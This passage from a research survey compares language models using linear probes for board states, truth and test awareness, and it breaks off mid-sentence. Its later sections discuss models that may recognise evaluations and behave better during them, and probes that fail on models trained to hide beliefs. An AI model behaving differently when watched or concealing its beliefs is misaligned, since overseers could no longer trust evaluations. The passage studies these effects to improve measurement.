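Probe accuracy ranks the models in the same order as distinction recall, so it is enough for picking the best model. But it understates how much the models differ. The second and third models are only seven points apart in probe accuracy, yet when one turn in ten is replaced, the second almost never reaches its destination and the third always does. Error rates show the difference more clearly, since the probe on the second model is wrong eight times as often. Even the best model failed the compression test for half of the states, despite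 its probe accuracy of 0.99.

We can learn almost nothing from the one-point difference in probe accuracy between the first two models. With 1% detours, 69% of the first model's routes were valid, compared with 52% of the second's, even though the second had the higher probe accuracy. When the experimenters chose the detours to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the two did about equally well.

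They also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes imply. It contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

The same tests separated two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. Vafa and colleagues say the two score similarly on the usual tests, including probes. The random-game model had a compression score of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while the championship model had 0.00 and 0.27. When a tenth of the moves were replaced, the random-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, and the championship model did so 5% of the time.

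Language models of the time had similar gaps on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters solved slightly fewer but had a higher compression score of 0.53.

### Objections to the map tests

A probe accuracy of 0.91 and a recall of 0.20 do not contradict each other, because the probe predicts only the intersection, while the tests also depend on where each street leads. A model can represent its location correctly and still have the wrong map of the streets. A state also includes the destination, which a model could fail to track while still scoring well on the probe. This probably explains little of the gap, because the legal turns at an intersection don't depend on the destination, and two states drawn at random almost always differ in the intersection too.

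The tests may also be unfair to models trained to pursue a goal. Training on shortest paths can lead a model to give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%, which the tests count as rejecting the turn. Training on random walks doesn't discourage any legal turn. Some of the shortest-path model's low recall may therefore reflect what it was trained to do.

Another weak point is the threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticise as ad hoc in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. The other two models had recalls of 0.29 and 0.23, so the best model came last on recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no model has a coherent map at any threshold, and their figures support this. But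 a ranking by recall alone depends on the threshold, much as a ranking by probe accuracy depends on the labels.

The detour results are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on a threshold. The model outputs its most probable turn, which either exists or does not. But detours put the shortest-path models on routes unlike any in their training data, where the probes might fail too. Running the probes on these routes would show whether a model's representations still encoded its position when it output an impossible turn.

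### Two chess models of different depth

The board-editing techniques had worked poorly on Othello-GPT trained on human games, possibly because there were only about 130,000 such games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, therefore turned to chess, where millions of human games are available online. He trained two transformers on the same 16 million games, written in ordinary chess notation, to predict one character at a time. Both have a width of 512, but one has 8 layers and the other 16.

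A linear probe assigned each square to one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece for either side). Karvonen labelled the pieces "mine" and "theirs" and trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. "Mine" therefore always means the same colour within each set of probes, so the labelling problem from Othello cannot arise.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Board probe at the best layer | 99.1% | 99.6% |
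| Board probe on an untrained copy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish | 46% | 64% |
| Legal moves on the edited board | 90.4% | 92.0% |

This is about as fair as a comparison of two models by probe accuracy can be. The width, training games and labels are the same, and the model with the higher probe score also plays better. Although the gap is only half a point, the probes misread about twice as many squares per board in the smaller model (0.6) as in the larger one (0.3).

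Even here, the choice of layer could reverse the result. The smaller model's probe accuracy peaks at layer 6, and the larger model doesn't reach a similar accuracy until layer 12. Probing both models at layer 6 would put the smaller one ahead.

The last row of the table comes from an intervention. Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to more than 90%. Without it, the illegal moves were mostly moves of the missing piece. The edits had side effects, such as making the positions of other pieces less distinct.

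Win rates can also understate a model's ability. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the two models' win rates fell to 15.7% and 16.7%, which makes the models look equal. A clear difference appeared only after he added a direction that separates games between strong players from games between weak ones. The win rates then rose to 31.3% and 43.2%. Both models had probably treated the strange openings as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

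### Twenty-four chess models with the same architecture

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, using six sets of games and four training objectives. All the models have 12 layers and a width of 768, so depth and width can't explain differences between them. For half of the models, they trained a linear board probe on the last layer together with the network, which pushed the network to make the board easy to read from that layer. For the other half, they trained the probe after the network, as is usual.

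To test how well they had learned the rules, the models played against opponents that always play legally but try to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent chooses the move that makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal continuation. Declaring the game over too early also counts as illegal. The table shows results for models trained on random games to predict the next token, with the figure for joint training after the arrow.

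| Training games | Probe accuracy | Legal moves in ordinary games | Success of the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 84.2% → 98.3% | 96.3% → 96.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| 2 million | 91.8% → almost 100% | 99.1% → 98.8% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| 10 million | 95.5% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97.2% → 97.6% |

Probe accuracy and legal moves both rise down the table as the training data grow. The columns show that joint training raises probe accuracy by as much as 14 points but makes the models no better at chess. Joint training changed the network being probed, so this differs from an ordinary probing comparison, but it shows that a network can store a nearly perfect, linearly readable copy of the board without playing any better. The five-point gap between A and B could arise in the same way if one model's training happened to make truth easier to read.

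Much of the accuracy also comes from empty squares. For the model trained on 500,000 random games, the ordinary probe classified 84.2% of all squares correctly, but only 60.1% of squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. For the model trained on 16 million human games, the figures were 97.0% and 91.8%. The second model scores higher on both measures, but excluding squares correctly predicted to be empty widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 32.

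Balogh and Jelasity then asked whether the probe and the model's own prediction depend on the same information. For each, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would alter its error most. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 models, with average cosine similarities between 0 and 0.034, where 1 means parallel.

The training task can explain this result for half of the models. They learned to predict the single move that was played, so much of their error came from the player's choice among legal moves, which can't be determined from the board. The other models learned to predict all the legal moves at once, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, but their directions were just as unrelated.

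One of the opponents tries to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. Of the illegal moves it provoked from models trained on the three largest datasets, 81% to 98% were also illegal on the board that the probe read. The model had therefore usually played a move that contradicted the board in its own last layer. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe extracts has no causal role in predicting moves.

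### What a last-layer test can miss

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they read and tested only the last layer. When Karvonen edited the board in his 8-layer model one layer at a time, the choice of layer mattered. Without any edit, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
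| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

At layer 5, the same kind of edit more than doubles the share of legal moves, so testing only layer 8 would have wrongly suggested that the board plays no part in choosing moves. The middle layers probably use the board to work out a move. By the last layer the choice has probably been made, and the model no longer uses the remaining information about the board, even though a probe can read it well.

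The two studies are therefore compatible. The models that Balogh and Jelasity trained may also use a board in their middle layers, which the tests in their study would not have detected. The contradictory illegal moves still need explaining, since a model that relied on a correct board should not have played them. The middle layers may have used a less accurate board than the one in the last layer, or the models may have made errors in working out a move from the board. Probing the middle layers during these games could help show which.

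Reading the last layer can also distort a comparison of scores. One of Balogh and Jelasity's datasets is the collection of 16 million human games that Karvonen used. Their model has 86 million parameters and an ordinary probe accuracy of 97.0%, while Karvonen's larger model has 50 million parameters and scores 99.6%. Both play legal moves about 99.8% of the time, so the lower probe score is weak evidence that the 86-million-parameter model represents the board less accurately. Balogh and Jelasity read the last layer, while Karvonen read a middle layer and trained separate probes for each player, and either of Karvonen's choices could explain the gap. Vafa and colleagues also read only the last layer, in networks of 12 and 48 layers, so their probe scores may not be comparable either.

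### Seven language models on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard compared models without board probes. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello games, both from scratch and from versions pretrained on language. With the full set of almost 24 million random games, every model made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, too rarely to rank them by this test. The models differed more when asked for two moves in a row. Among those trained from scratch, error rates ranged from 2.8% for Flan-T5 to 5.5% for LLaMA-2. Pretraining on language often made the models worse at the game, particularly when they had seen few games.

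Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal representations by looking for a linear map that turns one model's last-layer activations into another's for the same game. After alignment, the cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method. They regard this as stronger evidence that language models learn the layout of the board than probes provide, because the alignment uses no board labels.

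The evidence is weaker than it looks because the aligned models had seen only 20,000 games each. At that stage, the ones trained on random games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The models therefore did not share an accurate grasp of the rules, but they may have shared simpler information, such as how far the game had progressed and which squares were taken.

High similarity after alignment also needs a baseline. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each transformer on two versions of Othello at once and compared the directions that linear probes found for each version. In one pair, the rules were the same but the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The cosine similarity between the two versions' directions was 0.03 before alignment and 0.98 after the best rotation. Shuffled probes reached 0.68 when aligned the same way, so 0.98 is well above the baseline,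 but 0.7 would have meant very little. Yuan and Søgaard measured activations instead of probe directions, so their baseline would be different. Aligning untrained copies of their models would show what it is.

The scrambled game also shows that a probe trained in one setting can fail in another, even if the underlying representation is the same. Probes did transfer between versions that had different rules but the same tokens. For example, in a variant where captured discs disappear, directions from ordinary Othello could edit the model's representation of the board almost as well as the variant's own directions, although the two sets had a similarity of only about 0.67.

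Chawla and colleagues also found that board probes were less accurate on models trained on two games than on models trained on one, although the two-game models' predictions were only about half a percent worse. A lower probe score may therefore mean that a model represents a second game in the same activations while still playing the first almost as well.

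## Truth probes compared across language models

A truth probe will use any feature that separates the true sentences from the false ones, so comparisons across models depend heavily on how researchers write the sentences.

### Building a true/false dataset

Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote datasets for *The Geometry of Truth* that many later studies reuse. Each dataset has one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false statement about each, so a probe can't predict the label from the city's name alone. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, most statements ending in "China" might be true, and a probe could score well by detecting that word.

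Other datasets contain statements that translate Spanish words, compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), add "not" to another statement, or join two statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so the whole statement is true half the time.

True statements tend to be more probable as text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 when those statements were negated. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so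 a probe that works both on those datasets and on ones where probable statements tend to be true must detect more than plausibility.

A truth probe's score can depend on whether the test sentences end with a full stop. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so any difference between their activations at that token must come from the model's processing. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models, instead of 0.500, before any layer had processed the input.

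### From activations to a direction

The direction of a mass-mean probe is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Logistic regression can give a different direction, because it tilts its weights to cancel interference from any other feature that partly overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark show that under simple assumptions the tilted direction is Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. They applied this correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

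The choice of probe affects comparisons between models. Mass-mean probes generalised about as well as logistic regression on the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 but worse on the 7B version, so they show the smallest model trailing the larger ones by more than logistic regression does.

### Early claims, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair, one true and one false, lie far apart. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear probe on labelled statements for their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Levinstein and Herrmann then reported that this probe failed on statements containing "not". According to Marks and Tegmark, the unsupervised method had similar trouble.

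Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from three sizes of LLaMA-2 along the two directions of greatest variance. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Probes trained on one dataset also worked better on other datasets in the larger models. They concluded that a general representation of truth emerges with scale.

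### What the wording predicts

Garg also tested text-only classifiers on these datasets. Their accuracy was near chance on most, such as 46% on cities, but 97% to 99% on number comparisons. A classifier can do this without arithmetic, because a "larger than" statement that ends in "than ninety" is nearly always false. A probe that scores 99% on number comparisons therefore shows very little about the model.

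Testing a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on is harder, because a cue from one topic rarely helps with another. The table compares Garg's classifiers with the published mass-mean probes.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
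| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect more than wording, because number words don't help with Spanish vocabulary. But these rows are almost useless for ranking the models, because probe accuracy is close to perfect for both models.

In the last two rows, the 70B model leads by 48 points on "smaller than", but the 13B model leads by 38 points on negated cities. A researcher who tested only negated cities would conclude that the smaller model had the more general truth direction.

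### Eight Llama models and the word "not"

Bao and colleagues asked whether failures on negated statements come from the probes or from the models. They tested four Llama models, each in a base version and one tuned for chat or instructions. For each of six topics (animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries and Spanish translations), they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the same facts in negated form. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

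| Model | Layer (base, tuned) | Successful topics, base | Successful topics, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12, 13 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13, 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33, 33 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Mistral-7B, from another developer, succeeded on four topics. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, and that simple probes find them when they exist. The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which supports the second conclusion.

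The most informative comparison is between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and Bao and colleagues read the same layer in both base versions. Neither width nor the number of layers can explain why Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four topics and Llama-2-7B on none. Llama-3.1-8B is also much more capable, which fits their explanation well.

However, the success criterion is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. If each topic were independently equally likely to fall on either side of 0.5, a model would have a 34% chance of succeeding on four or more topics. It would have a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding on all six, and the same chance of succeeding on none. Four successes are therefore weak evidence of a consistent truth direction, while the zero for Llama-2-7B suggests that something systematic made its probes score below 0.5.

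A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 separates true from false negated statements almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse, so an AUROC well below 0.5 also doesn't mean that information is missing. Reusing the training facts in the negated statements may contribute to the reversal. Garg's classifier scored 0.35 on negated cities because it had memorised city–country pairs, and every pair reappeared with the opposite label. Testing the probes on negations of facts absent from their training data would remove this problem.

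### The polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the reversal in 2024. They found that the activations represent truth in two dimensions, one that separates true from false for all statements and one that changes sign when a statement contains "not".

Take the average activations of four groups: affirmative true, affirmative false, negated true and negated false. Let t_A be the difference between the two affirmative averages, true minus false, and let t_N be the same difference for the negated groups. Then define

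g = (t_A + t_N) / 2 and p = (t_A − t_N) / 2,

so that t_A = g + p and t_N = g − p. The vector g is the general truth direction, and p is the polarity direction. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_A. On negated statements, its average score for true ones exceeds its average score for false ones by

t_A · t_N = (g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|².

The probe tends to rank negated statements correctly if g is longer than p, and backwards if p is longer. The same model can contain both signals, so the probe's success on negated statements depends on which is stronger.

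In Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative direction t_A and the negated direction t_N was −0.415, which means the polarity-sensitive component p was longer than the general component g.

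Marks and Tegmark suggest that the polarity direction may represent close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a feature for close association matches truth in affirmative statements and contradicts it in negated ones. This feature is the same as b in the two-bit example, the truth of the claim without "not". A model with a strong association feature may encode just as much geographic information as one with a strong general truth direction.

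### Depth or knowledge?

The balance between the two directions changes across layers within a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. The same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

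They also calculated the fraction of truth-related variation that each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

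This weakens the capability explanation for the Llama results. Bao and colleagues probed both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B at layer 13, close to the depth where the result changes sign in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 is just after the crossover. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles at layer 12, and aligned later. If Llama-2-7B made the same transition at layer 16, its probes could fail on all six topics at layers 12 and 13 and succeed a few layers later.

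For each model, Bao and colleagues chose the layer where the average representations of true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. But Poulis and colleagues found that this measure peaks at different layers for different tasks. For Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak only for Spanish translations.

The depth of the transition might depend on capability. In a weaker model, the transition might occur in a later layer or not at all, and that would be a real difference between models. Showing this would require running the negation test at every layer of all eight models. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer, but their four models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters.

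Searching the layers is less of a problem for ordinary truth probes, which are trained and tested on the same kind of statement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that their accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested. But probes can be almost perfect on affirmative statements in layers where they completely fail on negated ones, so the best layer for one kind of statement may be a poor choice for the other.

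### Difficulty and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder by requiring the model to count, while using the same kind of facts as the simple city statements. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on this task reached an AUROC of only about 0.82. They were almost perfect when the list had two cities, probably because the model could check each city separately without counting, but their performance dropped as soon as the list had three.

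Probes trained on the two-city task reached 0.57 on the five-city task, so the direction that worked for easy statements worked poorly for harder ones. This pattern held in all four models. The harder statements are also longer, which may explain part of the drop. A low truth score on such statements is poor evidence that a model lacks information about where the cities are.

Arithmetic truth appeared later in the network than factual truth. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of about 0.65, but such probes did well at layer 25. If two models were compared at layer 12 on a mixture of sums and facts, the one that did its arithmetic in earlier layers would have an advantage, even if both got every sum right.

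Instructions changed the truth direction too. When the experimenters put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. The opening question alone had little effect, so the final "Answer:" cue was essential. Instructions also made some probes more general. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple city statements without instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

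### Eleven models on common misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* compared 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions. Each question comes with correct and incorrect answers, which the probes had to tell apart. No question appeared in both the training and test data, and the probes read each model at its best layer.

The three GPT-2 models, with 124 to 774 million parameters, had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84. The other eight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. Size may not be the cause of this gap, because the GPT-2 models are also several years older and are base models, while the larger models are all tuned to follow instructions. This comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

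Above 1 billion parameters, the scores have little relation to model size. The paper's Llama models scored 0.93 at 1 billion parameters, 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.92 at 8 billion, which doesn't fit its claim that scores rise with scale within a family. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score of any model, above the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's 0.95.

The experimenters reduced the activations to the directions most closely related to the labels and varied how many they kept. Every model did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. GPT-2 peaked at 0.76 with three and fell to 0.62 with 32, because the extra dimensions mostly added variation unrelated to correctness. With three dimensions for every model, the GPT-2 family scored 0.76 to 0.79 and the other models 0.86 to 0.95, so the gap remains when every final probe has the same number of weights. However, the reduction used the labels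 and each model's full activation width, so width could still have helped the larger models.

Probes trained on one model performed poorly on another. GPT-2's probe had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium under the same conditions. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48, where chance is 0.5. Each model needs its own probe anyway, so these failures are little evidence about what information either model encodes.

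Transfer between datasets is a better test, and it changes the ranking. The table gives AUROC on TruthfulQA, then the average on three other question datasets. The last column is for probes trained on several datasets and tested on a different one.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
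| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Mistral-7B ranks second on TruthfulQA but last when its probe is tested on other datasets, while Qwen2-7B ranks fourth on TruthfulQA and first in both other columns. Only the gap between the GPT-2 models and the rest remains after joint training. Probes trained on each of the other datasets found a signal, so the failures to transfer came from directions that differed between datasets. TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on a fourth dataset, HaluEval, where probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

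### Fourteen models and the facts they can produce

None of these comparisons checks the probe scores against a separate measure of what each model knows. Vicidomini made that check for 14 models, giving each one 200 factual prompts to complete and counting a fact as known if the correct answer appeared within eight tokens. Vicidomini then trained probes on 250 true/false pairs from the same collection of facts, choosing the layer separately for each model. The "single direction" is the main direction of difference within the pairs, found without fitting a classifier.

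| Model | Facts produced (of 200) | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 |
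| Gemma-2-2B-it | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Granite-1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 |
| Granite-3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 |

The full probe ranks the five Qwen models in the same order as the number of facts they produced. Some of the differences are tiny, but the two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. The rankings also agree for the Llama and Granite pairs. They disagree for the two Gemma models, but those differ by only two facts.

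The relationship is much weaker across families. The correlation over all 14 models is 0.42, which is too low to rule out chance with so few models. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B produced almost the same number of facts, yet their probes scored 0.759 and 0.882. Granite-1B produced the fewest facts, but its probe scored higher than Phi-2's and OLMo-2-1B's.

Either measure could be flawed. Vicidomini warns against comparing the number of facts across model families, because models differ in how they split text into tokens and how they tend to continue a prompt. A model may encode an answer but write something else first. The probe scores also depend on the readout: Llama-3.2-3B ranks first with the full probe and sixth with the single direction.

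A model can also memorise facts before it separates true from false statements linearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. This separation helped it predict the text that followed. Two networks that had memorised the same facts could therefore have very different truth probe scores if one had trained for longer, or on text where truth was a better guide to what came next.

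### The best-supported claim

The evidence best supports the claim that, within a model family, linear probes tend to detect the truth of simple factual statements more easily in more capable models. The LLaMA-2 transfer tests and Vicidomini's Qwen results both fit this pattern. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of readout, whose accuracy rose from 70.3% on Gemma-2-2B to 78.4% on Gemma-2-9B. The Llama scores on TruthfulQA and the LLaMA-2 scores on negated cities are exceptions.

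In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs, so the trend may not extend to models that conceal what they believe.

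The claim that only capable models have a truth direction that still works on negated statements has weaker support, because the main evidence comes from one layer per model and a very lenient criterion for success. Ranking models from different families by factual knowledge has the weakest support. If A and B came from different families, B's five-point lead would be less than half the gap between Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, which produced almost the same number of facts.

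## Whether the ranking of models survives a change of prompt, layer or readout

Comparing models with probes means choosing the wording around each test item, the layer, the tokens to read and the kind of probe. If model A scored higher under one reasonable set of choices and model B under another, neither result would show which model encodes the property better. With truth probes, the layer and the instructions could both change the result. The problem is clearest with probes for test awareness, meaning whether a model registers that it is being tested. Two studies used nearly the same method and found different trends, and a third then measured how much the wording contributes.

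### Two trends from one method

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such recognition in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with one answer that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. The probe direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, as in a mass-mean probe.

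They then applied the directions to 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary users. For each model they found the layer where AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction, and used that distance as the model's score. An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counted as much as one of 0.7. Scores tended to rise with model size, and their correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.60. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because the smaller ones scored unusually high, possibly because these models had been trained on test data.

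In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same questions and test prompts on 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family. In Gemma 2, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. The highest value, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none.

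Both studies could be right, since their main analyses have no model in common. But both relied on a single set of questions to define what a test looks like.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether the wording alone could produce either trend. The experiment paired each of six framings that announce a test, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, with each of six that describe deployment, such as a private chat. All 36 pairs used the same task texts, so any difference between the resulting probe directions had to come from the framing. Noël then applied each direction to the same 400 test prompts as in the earlier studies, again at the best layer.

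The table compares four Qwen2.5 models under three deployment framings, one per row. The test framing is always a trial watched by human supervisors. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
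| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The 7-billion-parameter model ranks first with the first framing and last with the second, while the smallest model ranks first with the third. Over all 36 framings, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21. The smallest model came first under 11 framings and the largest under 14. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because small models outscored large ones, a pattern that appeared under 18 of the 36 framings.

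A correlation over four models can easily be large by chance, so these swings might be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the test prompts in half and calculated the slope of each framing's trend on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which implies about 0.87 for the full set of prompts. Most of the variation between framings would therefore recur with new test prompts.

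The directions also depended much more on the framing than on the task text. Two directions built with the same framing from different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but two built with different framings had a similarity of 0.37. A single task text was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly. Adding more texts makes the estimate of that direction more precise, but doesn't make it match the direction from another framing.

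### How reliable is a ranking from one framing?

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a way to estimate how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. In an essay exam, the students are the objects of measurement, and the examiners and essay topics are facets, meaning conditions that could reasonably have been different. In a comparison of models by probe accuracy, the models are the objects, and the facets include the framing and the test items.

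A facet doesn't disturb a ranking if it affects every model equally. If one framing lowers all AUROCs by 0.05, the order stays the same. The trouble comes from interactions, where a framing helps one model more than another, as in these invented AUROCs:

| Framing | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | +0.02 |

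Testing ten times as many items with framing 1 would make it more certain that A leads with that framing, but would not show whether A leads with framings 2 and 3.

For a comparison that averages over k framings and n batches of test items, the reliability of the ranking is

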